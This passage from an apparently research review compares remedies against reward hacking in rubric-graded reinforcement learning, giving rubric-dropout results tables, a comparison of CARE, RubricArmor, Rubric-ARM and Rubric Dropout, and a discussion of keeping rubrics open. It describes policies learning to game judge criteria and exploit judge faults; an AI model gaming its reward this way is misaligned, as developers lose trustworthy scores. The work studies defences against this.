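The table gives the average reference score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600, after the undefended medical run had begun to decline.

| Test | Policy size (parameters) | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench-Hard | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
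| ResearchQA | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest medical gain, 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy, may be luck. When the researchers repeated that dropout run, it scored 23.1, about the same as the undefended one. They ran almost everything else only once, so the other medical gains, none more than 2 points, are also doubtful. The science results are stronger because all six dropout runs beat the undefended ones, and a gain of 7 points is more than twice the difference between the two repeated runs.

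Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The 2.8-point difference came from a setting tested with two pairs of runs, and in the other pair block dropout scored about a point lower.

Dropout runs still got worse after their peak. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with dropout had lost 18.0 and 16.4 points from their peaks by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. They finished near 53%, so a developer who stopped the undefended run at its peak of 67.5% would have a much better model than one who used dropout and trained to step 600. Dropout mainly reduces the damage from stopping late, and the warning signs from the previous section are still useful for deciding when to stop.

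Dropping some of the criteria needs no extra calls to the judge, and it barely affected the score on the full training rubrics. On the medical prompts, dropping 20% to 50% of criteria did no harm, while dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers lowered the reference score by 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that this gives the most weight to the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

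### Comparing and combining the remedies

| Remedy | Scorer used in training | Separate check | Main added cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge retrained on content-free answers (Zhao and colleagues) | No policy trained | Human verdicts on fixed answers | Retraining the judge |
| CARE (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 3 Pro, during training | Model answers and a comparison for each prompt at every step |
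| RubricArmor (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1, after training | Several rounds of model calls for each rubric |
| Rubric-ARM (Xu and colleagues) | Its own writer and judge | Standard benchmarks, after training | Training two models |
| Rubric Dropout (Yang, Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6, every 20 steps | None |

None of these studies relied on the training judge alone, but RubricArmor came closest, since its final judge was a larger model from the same family. CARE and Rubric Dropout provide the most relevant evidence because they tracked another model's judgments while the policy trained. They used different prompts, policies and judges, so their figures can't be ranked against each other. An AI judge can also be fooled, and neither study's check shows whether people would prefer the answers.

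The remedies address different faults, which is a good reason to combine them. Retraining the judge reduces wrong passes, while RubricArmor can supply missing criteria. Dropout corrects neither fault and only makes both harder to exploit reliably. He and colleagues combined penalties with a trained judge, and CARE combines vetoes with new quality criteria. Yang and colleagues describe RubricArmor as complementary to dropout but didn't test the two together. Gupta and Joshi also discuss ways of combining several judges, which face the same problem of shared errors that limits ensembles of reward models. They found that neither of the two methods they examined had been tested in training.

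Some of these changes could interfere with each other. If dropout removed a veto half the time, the trick that the veto is meant to block would be rewarded on those steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always apply, but they haven't tested this.

### Can a changing rubric stay open?

A rubric is useful partly because anyone can read the standard and dispute a mark. Dropout need not undermine this, because the rubric stays as written, the judge still grades every criterion, and the training program can record the full score without any extra grading. It works like an exam with a published syllabus, where candidates know what may come up but not which questions they will get. But a random subset of criteria would be a poor basis for a grade that someone might want to challenge, and Yang, Guo and colleagues always use the full rubric for evaluation.

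Adding criteria during training makes scores harder to compare. Under CARE, the final rubric depends on what the policy writes, so two runs that start with the same rubric may end with different ones. Within a run, a policy's proxy score can fall even as the policy improves, because the criteria have become stricter. Developers can save each version of the rubric to keep the standard open to inspection, and they can compare early and late answers by grading both with the same version. RubricArmor avoids the problem by finishing its revisions before training starts.

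Keeping criteria secret is easier to justify in the final test. If developers can read a benchmark's criteria, they can train on them. Keeping some prompts and their criteria private makes that harder, but outsiders then can't check whether the hidden criteria are sound. One compromise is to publish each set after its last use and write a new one for the next round, although scores from the two sets would have to be put on a common scale before anyone could compare them.
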